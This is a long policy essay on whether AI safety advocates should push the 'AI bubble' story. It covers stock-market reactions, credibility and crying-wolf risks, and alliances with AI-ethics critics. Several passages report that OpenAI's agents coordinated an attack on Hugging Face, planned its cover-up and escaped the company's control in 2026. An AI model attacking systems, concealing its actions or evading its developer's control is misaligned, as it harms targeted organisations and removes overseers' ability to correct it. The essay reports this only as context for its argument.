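The February 2026 scenario is the best evidence that a small group can move prices. Citrini Research, a little-known investment research firm, published an imagined memo from June 2028 in which AI had replaced so many office workers that unemployment had passed 10 per cent and share prices had collapsed. The next day investors sold shares in software, payments and food-delivery companies, which the scenario suggested AI agents would undercut. Investors were also worried about new tariffs, and IBM's shares fell 13 per cent that day after Anthropic said that Claude could help modernise programs written in COBOL, an old language still important to IBM's business.

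The scenario spread because it was vivid and new, but it didn't help anyone hoping to cut off AI funding. It depicted AI as extremely capable, and the companies that suffered were mostly ones that AI might harm. An investor who believed the scenario might have moved money into AI developers.

### How investors react to calls for slower development

On Saturday 12 September 2026 Dario Amodei, who could act on his own safety warning, published "We Must Pace the Frontier", and AI shares fell on the Monday. ynet's *למה מי שבנה את טרייד ה-AI עכשיו מבקש להאט אותו* reports that the Philadelphia chip index fell by more than 4 per cent, while *Musk And Altman Back Amodei's AI Slowdown Call* (Scott, 2026) reports a 5.9 per cent fall in chip stocks in a single session. Under30CEO's *AI Regulation Gets a Push From Anthropic and OpenAI* lists drops of 10.7 per cent at SoftBank, the Japanese investor that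 owns 13 per cent of OpenAI, and 6.3 per cent at SK Hynix, a South Korean memory-chip maker.

Hindustan Times' *AI stocks at risk?* attributes the selling to fear that developers may order fewer chips and data centres if they train new models more slowly. Amodei's essay therefore gave investors information about future sales, which a columnist's gloomy tone would not. Coxon and Hubinger had warned about extinction only days earlier, and ynet wrote that their warnings made the timing especially explosive, but neither of them controlled orders for chips.

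Some shares rose because of the same fears. Asianet Newsable's *AI Slowdown Debate Splits Tech CEOs* (2026) reports that CrowdStrike, a cybersecurity company, gained nearly 14 per cent that Monday. Its chief executive had argued that dangerous models were already available, regardless of what happened to future ones.

Several analysts thought the sell-off was excessive. Gene Munster of Deepwater Asset Management compared the proposed slowdown to driving at 195 mph instead of 200, and doubted that rivals would slow down even that much. Others pointed out that running existing models for customers would still require huge amounts of computing. The sell-off didn't cut off funding either, since Anthropic carried out its record share sale nine weeks later.

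On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay training its next model, and this time the company's shares rose. They opened about 7 per cent higher (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*) and closed up 15.9 per cent at $106.45 (WPXI, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*). The company's market value grew by about $190 billion in a day.

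One explanation for the $190 billion gain is that slower development saves money, with Világgazdaság arguing that Anthropic could run more efficiently and concentrate on earning revenue from its existing models, but the direct saving is far too small to account for the gain. Anthropic spent about $6.5 billion on computing for training, research and free users in the first half of the year, so halting all of it for six weeks would save about $1.5 billion, less than 1% of the gain.

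Investors may instead have hoped for a lasting truce in which every developer spends less on training and competes less fiercely. In September, Nikesh Arora, chief executive of the cybersecurity company Palo Alto Networks, had suggested that the campaign for a slower pace might be a commercial strategy as well as a safety effort. Jack Dorsey, who runs the payments company Block, also objected at the time to limits negotiated by the leading labs, arguing that protecting a company's commercial advantage is not a safety objective.

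The delay may also have had little to do with the rise. *Anthropic Aktie Prognose* (2026) lists speculation about strong November revenue, reports of Anthropic's research on encryption, and the shares' entry that day into MSCI's global indexes, which obliges funds tracking them to buy. 정 (2026), in *AI 개발속도 늦춰도 앤트로픽 16% 급등⋯뉴욕증시 동반 상승*, adds that bargain hunters bought after the price dipped below the offer price the week before. Chip shares also rose, by 2.7 per cent, the opposite of their reaction in September. *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) concludes that outsiders cannot tell which factor was decisive.

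Warnings from advocates had no obvious effect on Anthropic's flotation. Days before it, a coalition organised by the Center for AI Safety said that Anthropic was not a safe AI lab, and on the day more than 100 protesters gathered outside the company's San Francisco headquarters. The shares still closed that day 17 per cent above the offer price, though they might have risen further without the criticism.

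### How much a small movement could add

Advocates who spread the bubble narrative would be repeating what investors already hear from better-placed sources, including central banks. Even the heads of AI companies have joined in. Amodei complained in December 2025 that some competitors were "YOLO-ing", or taking reckless spending risks (Storyboard18, *Anthropic Chief Dario Amodei warns of AI bubble*, 2025). In November 2026, concern about returns on AI investment helped give the S&P 500 and the Nasdaq their worst November since 2008, according to 정, who also blames uncertainty over Nvidia's management and fear of higher interest rates.

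An ordinary campaign would probably move the market by less than Tetlock's column did, and the effect would disappear within days. There is a small chance that somebody would write another scenario that moved share prices as Citrini's did. But that person could not choose which shares fell, or keep them down for the months or years it would take to affect a well-funded developer.

Advocates' words are more likely to hasten a crash than to cause one. If lenders were already close to refusing new loans, a frightening story might make them refuse a few days or weeks earlier. García's results support this possibility, though the effects he found are small and he studied newspapers rather than campaigns. Companies that must borrow soon, such as CoreWeave, which rents out computing for AI, would be most exposed. Google and Anthropic have enough cash to wait, so a successful campaign would hurt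 companies like CoreWeave well before it hurt the developers that worry advocates most.

Advocates can influence AI companies' finances more by changing the law than by talking about a bubble. Investors sold in September because Amodei could slow his own company and perhaps persuade others to follow. They sold in November partly because they expected the new Congress to regulate AI. A credible bill to cap training would give them a similar reason to expect fewer chip orders, whether or not they thought AI was a bubble.

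### Betting on a fall

A donor who fears that a crash would wipe out AI safety funding might reasonably buy investments that gain when AI shares fall. The same investments look very different if the donor also pays for a campaign to convince the public that AI is a bubble, because the donor would then profit from its success.

Short selling is legal in the United States, and so is criticising a company while betting against it, but making false or misleading statements to profit from the trade can be securities fraud. Market-abuse rules in the European Union and Britain also cover people who take a position, give a public opinion on the investment and then profit from the effect on its price. Such people must disclose their interest when they give the opinion.

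The US Justice Department has investigated prominent activist short sellers for possible manipulation. Financial Advisor's *Hedge Funds Ensnared in Expansive DOJ Probe Into Short Selling* reports that Mitts and about a dozen other law professors urged the Securities and Exchange Commission to write new rules for short sellers.

An advocacy group can avoid most of the risk by not betting against companies it criticises. It should also ask its main donors whether they hold such bets, and disclose them if it accepts the money. It should do the same with large holdings of AI shares, since donors who own them stand to lose money if the group persuades anyone to sell.

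## What would the bubble story do to advocates' credibility?

Advocates' words may have little effect on share prices, but officials, journalists and opponents can quote them for years. A crash would embarrass advocates who said that powerful AI was coming soon, and continued progress would embarrass those who called AI a bubble if their listeners took "bubble" to mean that the technology was weak. Anyone who has said both could lose credibility either way, even though the two claims are consistent.

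### Advocates who said that AI was coming fast

Leicht calls AI policy "overexposed" to a burst bubble. Writing in 2025, he observed that nearly everyone who works on policy for advanced AI tells officials that the technology will matter more than they expect. These experts earned trust because AI kept improving faster than others had predicted. They quoted the most impressive test results and the largest investment figures, and avoided public pessimism about progress. If AI shares crash, officials may conclude that the experts were wrong, even if the models are still improving.

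He expects at least four consequences:

- The people who persuaded officials to take AI seriously would lose credibility. Officials keep meeting notes and policy memos, and would compare them with what the same people said after the crash. AI companies would suffer most, because they made the boldest predictions to the largest audiences.
- Policies that promote AI would lose support. Governments justified faster permits and subsidies by promising economic and military strength, so environmentalists, copyright holders and unions who lost those arguments would say that the crash had proved them right.
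- Politicians would find it easier to dismiss proposals for preventing catastrophes, which depend on a belief that AI will become very powerful. In Leicht's view these proposals already lack a political home, because the right dislikes regulation and the left distrusts Silicon Valley's predictions.
- Populist measures against AI would become more attractive, since politicians could ignore experts who seemed to have been wrong.

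Some advocates would welcome an end to subsidies for AI companies, but they would have less influence over whatever came next.

Todd gave a similar warning in 2024. He thought that after a crash the public might dismiss people who had warned about AI as alarmists, or as having fallen for another bubble. He did not think this reaction would be rational. A halving of AI share prices would hardly change his own view of how much effort AI safety deserves.

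The AI safety researcher Leo Gao adds that a crash would make early predictions of AGI look worse than an ordinary forecasting error would. If AGI takes longer than an advocate predicted but there is no crash, the advocate was wrong about a date. After a crash, Gao expects opinion to flip from treating AGI as inevitable to treating it as impossible, and many people to go along. People who had lost money would plausibly also look for someone to blame.

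In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, Marcus already blames "doomers", a mocking name for people who warn of AI catastrophe, for giving AI companies free publicity by insisting that large language models would soon change the world. He thinks this talk also helped convince the White House that the models were vital to the country's survival. The accusation is only partly fair, because the companies promoted themselves much harder than their critics promoted them, but it would be easy to believe after a crash.

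The sell-off of November 2026 was a partial test of Leicht's theory. By late November the US chip index was about 40 per cent below its peak, yet Congress and several state legislatures are still working on rules for AI. This is weak evidence against him, because Anthropic still raised a record sum, which gave officials less reason to conclude that the boom was over. Legislators may also have kept going because advocates have new evidence. When Leicht wrote, advocates relied mainly on forecasts, test scores and investment figures. The July attack on Hugging Face has since given officials a reason to worry that does not depend on share prices.

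### How critics used GPT-5

The disappointing launch of GPT-5 damaged advocates' credibility in August 2025, without any crash. Altman had compared the model to an expert with a doctorate in every subject, and many people expected a big step towards AGI. Instead, users ran into technical faults and found that OpenAI had cut off its older models without warning, a decision it soon reversed. More than 4,000 people signed a petition to bring one of those models back. In his New Yorker essay *What if AI Doesn't Get Much Better Than This?*, Newport found GPT-5 slightly better than earlier models at some tasks and worse at others, and suggested that critics like Marcus now seemed moderate.

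Within days David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI, declared that "The Doomer narratives were wrong". Marginal Revolution's *David Sacks is correct* (2025) reprints his argument. Sacks said doomers had predicted a "rapid take-off", in which the leading model improves itself, leaves its rivals far behind and quickly becomes superintelligent. He argued that the leading models instead had similar test scores, kept overtaking one another and were developing different strengths. Fortune (2025) reported the same post as reassurance about the economy, since Sacks also thought predictions of mass job losses were overhyped.

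Similar scores gave Sacks evidence that no company had pulled far ahead by August 2025, but they didn't show that the models were weak or that no company would pull ahead later. He acknowledged that models were improving strongly, and Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025) quotes his caveat that the situation "could change". His colleague Sriram Krishnan went further, calling the idea of imminent AGI "effectively proven wrong". According to Leicht, policymakers were asking him whether GPT-5 was a flop and what that meant for AI.

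Defenders of the advocates replied that critics had misread the launch. Transformer's *GPT-5’s botched launch has serious consequences* blamed OpenAI for giving the GPT-5 name to a modest upgrade when it had larger models on the way. It expected officials to accept the story of a slowdown and feel less urgency about preparing for powerful AI. Steady progress looks slower when measured against more recent models. Obsolete's *No, AI Progress is Not Grinding to a Halt*, by the journalist Garrison Lovely, pointed out that reviewers were comparing GPT-5 with rivals only a few months old, whereas they had compared GPT-4 with much older technology.

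For MIT Technology Review, Lovely later interviewed 20 people who study or advocate AI safety. *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, on his site Obsolete, contains the first part of the article. Most interviewees had come to expect dangerous AI slightly later, and they generally regarded the bubble talk as a minor setback. Jeffrey Ladish was thankful for the extra time. Others feared that Washington would overreact to a short-term disappointment and undo laws such as California's SB 53, which regulates the most advanced AI.

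Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, told Lovely that the case for worrying "isn't about imminence". Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, said that AI safety would be urgent even if AGI might take 30 years. She also stressed how far expectations had moved, recalling in her first Substack post a 2016 essay that took 8,500 words to defend a greater than 10 per cent chance of advanced AI by 2036. By 2025 many people in the field would have called 2036 late.

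These answers work for Russell and Toner but not for every advocate. Wong's *The AI doomers are getting doomier* (2025), in The Atlantic, quotes Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute saying in August 2025 that AI was "two years away from something we could lose control over". Nate Soares, another prominent advocate, told Wong there was no time left to build adequate safeguards. An official who heard Tegmark in August and Russell a few months later might reasonably have thought the movement was changing its story, although the two men had never made the same claim.

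The criticism continued into December, when Krishnan wrote that "timelines keep expanding", according to Transformer's *The worst (and funniest) AI takes of 2025*. The mood changed during the summer of 2026, after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. The Nation's *Time Has Run Out for AI Risk Deniers* told its left-wing readers to be afraid and to demand aggressive regulation. It quoted Ajeya Cotra, one of the researchers who investigated the attack, who felt that the attack was more than halfway to a full AI takeover. Advocates therefore needed about a year to recover. A frightening incident helped them more than better arguments did, and they could not count on another such incident after a crash.

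### Advocates who called AI a bubble

An advocate who joined the bubble talk in August 2025 would have had a difficult year defending it. METR estimated in *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) that GPT-5 had a 50% chance of completing tasks that take a skilled person about three and a half hours. A later correction lowered such figures by up to a fifth. Claude Mythos Preview, which METR evaluated in March 2026, reached at least 16 hours. Singal reports in *How To Navigate The Increasingly Unhinged AI-Commentary Cacophony* that many programmers now supervise AI agents instead of writing code.

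AI can be in a financial bubble even while the technology improves as quickly as it is now. But many people who hear talk of a bubble also hear a claim that AI's abilities are overhyped, and some of the bubble story's best-known proponents make both claims. In *AI's 'existential risks' are all hype*, McNamee (2026), an early investor in Google and Facebook, warns of a dangerous financial bubble and denies that rogue technology will kill anyone. A safety advocate who shared his article for its financial warning would also be spreading his dismissal of their main concern.

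People who bet against AI progress have a poor record. In *An Open Letter To Steven Pinker On AI*, Alexander recalls a 2022 argument about GPT-3, which could not reliably count the trophies on a table after someone added one to two others. The psychologist Steven Pinker doubted that larger models would overcome such failures, but GPT-4 did. In 2023 Pinker still doubted that AI would improve exponentially. Alexander chose these examples to argue against Pinker, and he accepts that progress will eventually level off, but he says nobody has given a good reason to expect it to stop at any particular level.

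Some parts of Marcus's summer 2025 list of language models' weaknesses have held up better than others. He wrote that he was "hard-pressed to find any domain" in which the models acted without human intervention, and he saw no sign that they could outcompete scientists and technologists except in menial work such as completing lines of code. A year later, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents had planned an attack and its cover-up among themselves. He also forecast that developers would not fix every weakness on the list within 24 to 36 months. That may still be right, because the list also includes hallucination and unreliable reasoning.

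An advocate could also be right about valuations and look wrong for years, as Marcus found. There may never be a clear verdict, because investors might settle into a more careful enthusiasm for AI without a hard crash, as The Week reported in late October. Someone who had predicted a crash would then have to explain why it had not happened, while AI systems became more capable.

Advocates who wrongly call AI a bubble would also lose credibility at a worse time than those who predict powerful AI too early. After a premature prediction, the public stops listening when the danger is probably further away than the advocate thought. If an advocate has persuaded people that AI is a bubble and AI keeps improving, the public stops listening as the danger gets closer, and the advocate would have to convince the same people that a technology they had learned to dismiss could kill them. The difference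 is smaller if debt or interest rates cause the crash, since the models would still be improving while the public ignored warnings about them.

### The charge of crying wolf

Critics often accuse advocates of crying wolf. Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse* (2026) argues more generally that people always expect technology to destroy civilisation. It cites fears of nuclear war, pollution and resource exhaustion, overpopulation, and global warming, and notes that civilisation has survived so far. It accepts that each prediction deserves separate consideration.

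Some versions of this history are exaggerated. The investor Sarah Guo has said that everything from trains to electricity "was considered the end of the world at some point". Palladium's survey finds no popular fear of a technological apocalypse in either industrial revolution, apart from intellectuals' worry that coal would run out.

A run of disasters that did not happen is also weaker evidence against the warnings than it seems. Suppose each of the four dangers on Palladium's list had a 10 per cent chance of destroying civilisation by now. The chance of surviving all four would be 0.9⁴, or about 66 per cent, so even a society that issued only sensible warnings would probably see all four come to nothing. And if a prediction of extinction came true, nobody would be left to record it. Rode and Fischbeck (2021), in *Apocalypse Now?*, counted 79 predictions of climate catastrophe since 1970,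 48 of which had already passed their dates. They argue that such failures still damage the credibility of climate science.

A successful warning can look like a false alarm. Programmers spent years fixing the Y2K bug, which could make computers misread the year 2000, and many people remember the episode as a panic over nothing.

Critics accuse AI safety advocates in particular of making predictions with specific dates that then failed. The *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose said in late 2024 that people were starting to discount advocates' warnings because companies kept releasing systems and the world did not end. Around that time, a supporter of AI safety asked on Twitter for a specific prediction of AI catastrophe that had already failed, and received no clear example. The post reached fewer than 10,000 people, many of them sympathetic, so the search was far from thorough.

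It did find warnings with thresholds that were too low. In 2023 The Future Society, a policy organisation, proposed rules that would class models trained with at least 10²³ computing operations as a possible existential risk, although companies had already released models above that threshold. This was not a prediction, but repeated warnings at low thresholds can have the same effect on listeners.

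The table lists some of the best-known forecasts that advocates and sceptics have made since 2022.

| Source and date | Forecast | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Steven Pinker, 2022 | Larger models would not overcome GPT-3's simple failures | GPT-4 overcame many of them |
| Geoffrey Hinton, 2023 | Smarter-than-human AI in 5 to 20 years | Due between 2028 and 2043 |
| *AI 2027*, April 2025 | A scenario in which AI becomes all-powerful by 2027 | Not yet due, but the authors later moved their dates back |
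| Gary Marcus, summer 2025 | Developers will not fix all the main weaknesses of language models in 24 to 36 months | Due between mid-2027 and mid-2028 |
| Max Tegmark, August 2025 | AI that people could lose control over in two years | Due in August 2027 |
| Jacob Coxon, September 2026 | AI could kill everyone by the end of the decade | Open until 2030 |

Casey Mock, a writer whom Marcus quotes with approval, says that doomers' predictions have been wrong "nearly without exception". The table does not support this claim, because the dates for most of the advocates' forecasts have not yet passed. Tegmark's forecast may have come partly true early, since OpenAI's agents escaped its control in July 2026 and the company learned of the attack from Hugging Face. OpenAI regained control, so the incident was not the permanent loss of control that advocates fear most.

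The more serious problem lies ahead, because nobody can say that Coxon's forecast has failed until 2030. Even then, the word "could" leaves room for argument, but advocates who point to it will sound evasive if nothing terrible has happened. Moving a date back also hurts credibility. eWeek's *How AI Progression May Be Buying Humanity Time* reported the revision of *AI 2027* and noted that the new version no longer predicted whether or when AI might destroy humanity. The supporter who searched for failed predictions suggested a fair limit of about ten years, after which critics would be justified in saying that the movement cried wolf if AI able to disempower humanity had not appeared.

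Research on other kinds of warning suggests that false alarms do harm. Simmons and Sutter (2009), in *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, compared American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that they killed and injured more people in areas with more false alarms. An increase of one standard deviation in the rate of false alarms was associated with 12 to 29 per cent more expected deaths. Tornado warnings are frequent and local enough for people to judge them by experience, so they are only a rough guide to warnings about a single global catastrophe.

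How confidently people give a warning also affects how much credibility they lose if it is wrong. In *Calibration Trumps Confidence as a Basis for Witness Credibility*, Tenney, MacCoun, Spellman and colleagues (2007) asked people to judge witnesses who had made an error. Witnesses who had been confident about the mistaken detail lost more credibility than those who had expressed doubt about it.

Forecasters measure something similar with the Brier score, which is the squared difference between the probability a person gave and the outcome, counted as 1 if the event occurred and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. Suppose one advocate gives AGI a 90 per cent chance of arriving by 2028 and another gives it 30 per cent. They would score 0.81 and 0.09 respectively if it does not arrive by then, and 0.01 and 0.49 if it does.

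Todd therefore wants advocates to say before a crash that one is possible. He also wants them to avoid hyping short-term progress, because the hype makes the case for AI safety seem to depend on that progress. Leicht doubts that such hedging still helps. He says the public does not notice fine distinctions, and sceptics treat every hedge as a sign that the bubble is about to burst. He would rather advocates did nothing when the bubble bursts.

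Leicht is probably right about the public, but his own point about meeting notes supports Todd's view about officials, because an official who looks up an old memo will also find any doubts recorded in it. Advocates who need a mass movement face a harder choice, since a warning full of caveats may not persuade anyone to march. They could still say that even a 10 per cent chance of catastrophe is intolerable, which is urgent and honest about the odds.

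### Promoting a claim without believing it

Some advocates sincerely believe that AI is a bubble. Others might privately expect AI to transform the economy but promote the bubble story anyway because they hope a crash will slow AI companies. Their old interviews, posts and funding applications would probably reveal what they really expect.

Johnston (2026), in *Who is behind the AI safety backlash?*, shows how easily one person can search such a record. Using AI tools, he collected more than 10,000 tweets and sorted them into nine lines of attack on AI safety advocates. The opponents he was studying could search advocates' records the same way, and he reports that they were already looking for "reputational vulnerabilities" after Coxon's resignation.

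Critics called effective altruism a "doomer cult" and linked AI safety to the "woke left". Their main accusation was that worry about AI is a "psyop", a paid campaign to manipulate the public. Johnston traced much of the traffic to accounts connected to the AI industry or the White House, but he also found critics with no known industry ties and accepted that well-funded safety groups deserve scrutiny. A leaked message in which an advocate admitted promoting the bubble narrative for effect would be better evidence of manipulation than anything these critics have posted.

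Insincerity would also weaken advocates' best defence against the theory that AI companies talk about extinction to advertise their products or to win rules that shut out competitors. In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) points out that the companies' leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and in many cases before the industry existed. He also cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 AI researchers, mostly academics, in which over half saw at least a 10 per cent chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. Consistency makes a recent commercial motive less likely, though it cannot prove that a belief is correct. An advocate who has predicted very powerful AI for ten years and then starts calling it an overpriced toy can no longer use this argument.

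Listeners may discount even a true statement if they suspect its motive. Leicht thinks Altman said investors were overexcited in August 2025 so that he could point to the remark after a sell-off. He considers the move clever but obvious to policymakers, and says it isn't working very well. Altman had a company to protect, while an advocate could at least claim to gain nothing personally from a crash, provided that neither they nor their donors had bet on one.

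*Why Do We Hate Hypocrites?* (Jordan, Sommers, Bloom and colleagues, 2017) found that people dislike hypocrites largely because their condemnation of a behaviour falsely suggests that they avoid it. People judged those who admitted to the behaviour less harshly. The experiments were about personal morality, not political campaigns, but they suggest that advocates would lose less credibility by being open about a mixed position than by concealing it. An advocate could say, "I expect AI to become very powerful, I don't know whether the shares are overpriced, and I worry about how much these companies are borrowing." Although that would make a poor slogan, it would be hard to use against the advocate later.

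Even if advocates who expect a catastrophe within a few years think their reputations are worth sacrificing, they would achieve very little, because an ordinary campaign could not move AI shares for long. They would also harm other advocates, since opponents who discovered one deceptive campaign would have good reason to blame the whole movement.

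## Should safety advocates ally with critics who call AI overhyped?

An advocate who refuses to promote the bubble narrative could still campaign alongside people who believe it. Many critics who call AI overhyped want to restrain the same companies that safety advocates do, and they have an audience on the political left that AI safety groups have struggled to win over. But these critics agree on little except their dislike of the companies' marketing, so an alliance may make sense with some of them and be impossible with others.

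### What the critics believe

Emily Bender and Alex Hanna hold the strongest version of the capability claim. Bender's encyclopedia article *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) argues that the term has never named a coherent set of technologies. She says researchers coined it to win funding for a summer project in 1956, and salespeople now use it to lump together protein models, chess programs and chatbots, so that each seems cleverer by association. Chatbots impress people most because readers make sense of a sentence by imagining what its writer meant, even when the "writer" is a program choosing likely next words. Bender calls this a parlour trick. In *The AI Con*, she and Hanna argue that the harm comes from what companies do with the illusion. According to Publishers Weekly's review, the book points out that "driverless" taxis often need remote drivers, and accuses companies of using AI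 to undermine workers even though it is less capable than they claim.

Timnit Gebru, who founded the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR), objects mainly to the people building AI and their goals. She and the philosopher Émile Torres use the acronym TESCREAL for a group of movements that includes transhumanism, effective altruism and longtermism, the view that improving the far future is a moral priority. They trace these movements to twentieth-century eugenics and say the ambition to build AGI comes from the movements. Much of the AI safety movement also grew out of these movements, so Gebru and Torres distrust it too. Yet they end their 2024 paper by urging researchers to build systems for defined tasks, which engineers can test, instead of one machine meant to do everything. Many safety advocates also want this, though for a different reason.

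The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor are the mildest of these critics. In their newsletter, they describe AI as "transformative but normal technology, not superintelligence". They expect it to change society as electricity and the internet did, and in slides for his talk *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan expects the transformation to take decades. The journalist Derek Thompson reports their view that new technologies normally create bubbles, so a crash would not surprise them or make them think AI is useless.

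Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm and writes a newsletter about the technology industry, focuses on the finances of AI. Observational Epidemiology's *What we're talking about when we talk about the AI bubble* (2026) calls him essential reading on the AI stock bubble, which the blog treats as separate from the bubble in hype. Zitron does not separate the two, and he dismisses forecasts of powerful AI as propaganda.

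The AI Now Institute worries most about the power of large technology companies, and Sarah West sees a bubble partly as a risk to taxpayers, who may have to pay for a bailout. The institute has also publicised a podcast in which West and two others discussed how a crash could change AI policy and public opinion. It is therefore already thinking, as Remmelt Ellen is, about the political opportunity a crash could create.

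### Does talk of doom advertise the product?

In an interview with KQED, Bender and Hanna describe AI "boosters" and "doomers" as two sides of the same coin. A warning that AI may kill everyone implies that AI is extraordinarily powerful, which is what the companies want investors to believe. net.wars' *The AI Con* (2025), another review of their book, adds that they think both camps ignore present harms and that doomers use "fake scenarios" to frighten people. They also doubt that the doomers' concern runs very deep. Eye magazine quotes them as saying that people who worry about humanity's future should be building support for cutting carbon emissions, but AI developers are instead racing to build models that use ever more energy.

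The critics are partly right about the companies. *The future of alignment if LLMs are a bubble*, a LessWrong post by a writer who takes the danger seriously, says that OpenAI in particular has used the risk of AGI to generate excitement and raise its valuation. The post calls this worse than a lie because the hype weakens warnings about what it considers the greatest danger in history.

Whether the warnings raise share prices is less clear. AI shares fell after Amodei called for slower development in September, and Anthropic's rose after it announced a delay in November, but other news could explain part of either move. Advocates also have a good answer on motive. Scott Alexander points out that many of the people giving these warnings were already giving them before there was an industry to advertise. Even when a company repeats a claim out of self-interest, the claim may be true.

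Critics' least supported claim is that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, ran three survey experiments with more than 10,000 people. Those who read about catastrophic risks became more worried about them, but no less worried about bias or misinformation. Häggström (2024), in *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety*, reviews two earlier studies with similar results. One found that after the extinction warnings of spring 2023, attention to AI ethics grew substantially over the rest of the year. In the other, an experiment, people who had first read about AI safety were more willing to support action on AI ethics. But survey answers don't show how money is spent, and none of these studies rules out competition for the attention of legislators or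 foundations.

### Scherer's argument against accepting the premise

Matthew Scherer, a fellow at the anti-monopoly Open Markets Institute, has made the fullest case against taking up the warnings. In a 2026 article for the LPE Project, he observes that politicians of every kind now assume AI will transform society. Some criticise its effects on the electric grid or children's mental health, but he calls them "critics, not skeptics".

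Scherer's main example is Bernie Sanders, the left-wing senator from Vermont. In autumn 2025 Sanders published a report warning that AI could replace up to 97 million American jobs in ten years. His staff got the number by asking ChatGPT to read federal job descriptions and estimate which occupations were most vulnerable. In February 2026 Sanders told the Senate that knowledgeable people thought superintelligent AI could threaten the human race. He then met Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and in March he released a video interview with Claude about privacy. Scherer thinks Sanders saw a chance for an alliance of convenience, since he and Yudkowsky both support a moratorium on building data centres, but was wrong to take it, because even a senator hostile to the technology industry had accepted its central story.

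Scherer rejects that story partly because language models predict plausible text without regard to truth, which he believes makes their errors permanent. AI agents are language models linked together or connected to other software, and he says they often repeat and amplify those errors. Automation eliminates jobs by making each worker more productive, but he finds no measurable productivity gain across the economy. He cites surveys in which most companies saw no return on generative AI, and an experiment in which it made programmers 19 per cent slower though they believed it had made them faster. He argues that many firms that blame AI for redundancies would have cut the jobs anyway, and that others use the threat of replacement to make staff accept lower pay and harder work.

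He concludes that the bubble is the real threat to jobs. Many data-centre loans fall due within a few years, so a crash is likely if an AI revolution merely arrives more slowly than investors expect.

He therefore argues that once policymakers accept that a transformation is imminent, they discuss only how to respond, and the industry has an advantage in that discussion. He wants them to publicly reject that premise.

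The strategy works only if the facts support it, as Scherer accepts when he writes that deferring to the premise would make sense if it had merit. His claims about productivity have held up fairly well, but his claims about capability have not. METR, which ran the experiment on programmers with early-2025 tools, said in February 2026 that developers were probably getting more benefit from newer ones. The agents that attacked Hugging Face in July made plenty of mistakes, but they coordinated a real break-in.

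Accepting that AI will be powerful did not make Sanders friendlier to the industry, since he backs a moratorium that it would hate. Other politicians also expect AI to be powerful, but they say the United States must build it faster than China. The belief alone does little to determine which policies people support, because that also depends on whether they think anyone can control AI.

Scherer is most persuasive about workers. An employer who threatens to replace staff with software benefits when a senator reports that the software could replace 97 million people. Advocates who want unions as allies should therefore avoid repeating such numbers without good evidence.

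Scherer's attack on Yudkowsky is weaker. He stresses that Peter Thiel, the billionaire investor and Trump donor, financed Yudkowsky's research institute in its early days. But Thiel has since turned against Yudkowsky, and in lectures in 2025 named him as an example of the kind of person who might be the Antichrist.

### The case for an alliance

The LessWrong post argues for working with "traditional AI ethics people", who study harms such as bias and manipulation. Its author concedes that their concerns can seem parochial and that their solutions may not work on superintelligent systems, but gives these reasons for an alliance:

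- Advocates who hope to shape the long-term future cannot leave its moral and political content for someone else to work out later.
- Each group could learn from the other, and advocates could encourage ethicists to develop ideas that would still work on more powerful systems.
- Companies would find it harder to divide their critics by professing concern about superintelligence while resisting laws on present harms.

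The post also claims that present harms are small examples of the problem safety researchers study. For example, a recommendation algorithm with the simple goal of maximising viewing time can learn to exploit people's weaknesses, which nobody intended. Both sides can discuss such harms without settling what AI will be able to do in ten years.

The author assumes that a bubble would mean language models are not a route to AGI. That does not follow, but the author says some of the recommendations would be sensible anyway. The goodwill is also unequal. The post recommends Zitron's research but warns that he is "extremely uncharitable towards AI safety", and it quotes him calling the people behind *AI 2027* grifters who should have been "mocked and shunned".

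Olle Häggström, a Swedish mathematician who places himself mostly on the safety side, noticed the same imbalance. He expected AI ethicists and safety advocates to accuse each other equally of stealing attention, but found that calls for the other side to be quiet came overwhelmingly from the ethicists. He complains that Gebru and Torres quoted Geoffrey Hinton saying that machine takeover was a more serious threat than bias, but cut the end of the sentence, where Hinton said bias and discrimination need urgent action.

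He still wants an alliance. The debate has a third side, the accelerationists, who think that the worst danger is excessive regulation. Häggström points out that people have proposed every possible pairing:

- In a public debate in June 2023, Yann LeCun, an accelerationist, and Melanie Mitchell, an AI ethicist, argued together that AI is not an existential threat.
- Torres groups safety advocates with accelerationists, and expects them to join the race to superintelligence once they think they can control it.
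- Häggström himself would put ethicists and safety advocates together, because both want caution.

He admits that Torres has some evidence, since the heads of the leading AI companies signed a statement on extinction risk and kept racing. He advises safety advocates to stop relying on longtermism in public. Talk of people living millions of years from now puts off critics like Gebru, and people who may die within a few years don't need it.

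AI ethics and AI safety research appear to share some concerns. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, compared the titles and abstracts of 1,770 AI ethics papers and 1,780 AI safety papers. The ethics papers focused on injustice and concrete harms, and the safety papers on anticipating what more capable systems might do, but concerns about transparency, reproducibility and weak governance appeared in both. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh recommend working on shared problems like these while stating openly where the two sides cannot agree. They warn against an arrangement in which the two groups attend the same meetings and state their own priorities but avoid the difficult questions.

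Common research interests do not guarantee political cooperation. In a 2023 post excerpted by OODA Loop, Bender objects to the word "schism" because it implies that the two groups were once one. An appeal to reunite won't persuade someone who holds that view, though she might still support a particular law.

### Which measures could both sides support?

*Bridging the gap* (Stix and Maas, 2021) applies legal scholar Cass Sunstein's idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement" to AI policy. In such an agreement, people back the same rule for different reasons, without trying to agree on those reasons. This kind of agreement is easy to reach on some measures safety advocates want and almost impossible on others.

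| Measure | Main supporters | Does it need the premise that AI will be very powerful? |
|---|---|---|
| Data-centre moratorium | Sanders, Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, Yudkowsky, environmental groups, local residents | No |
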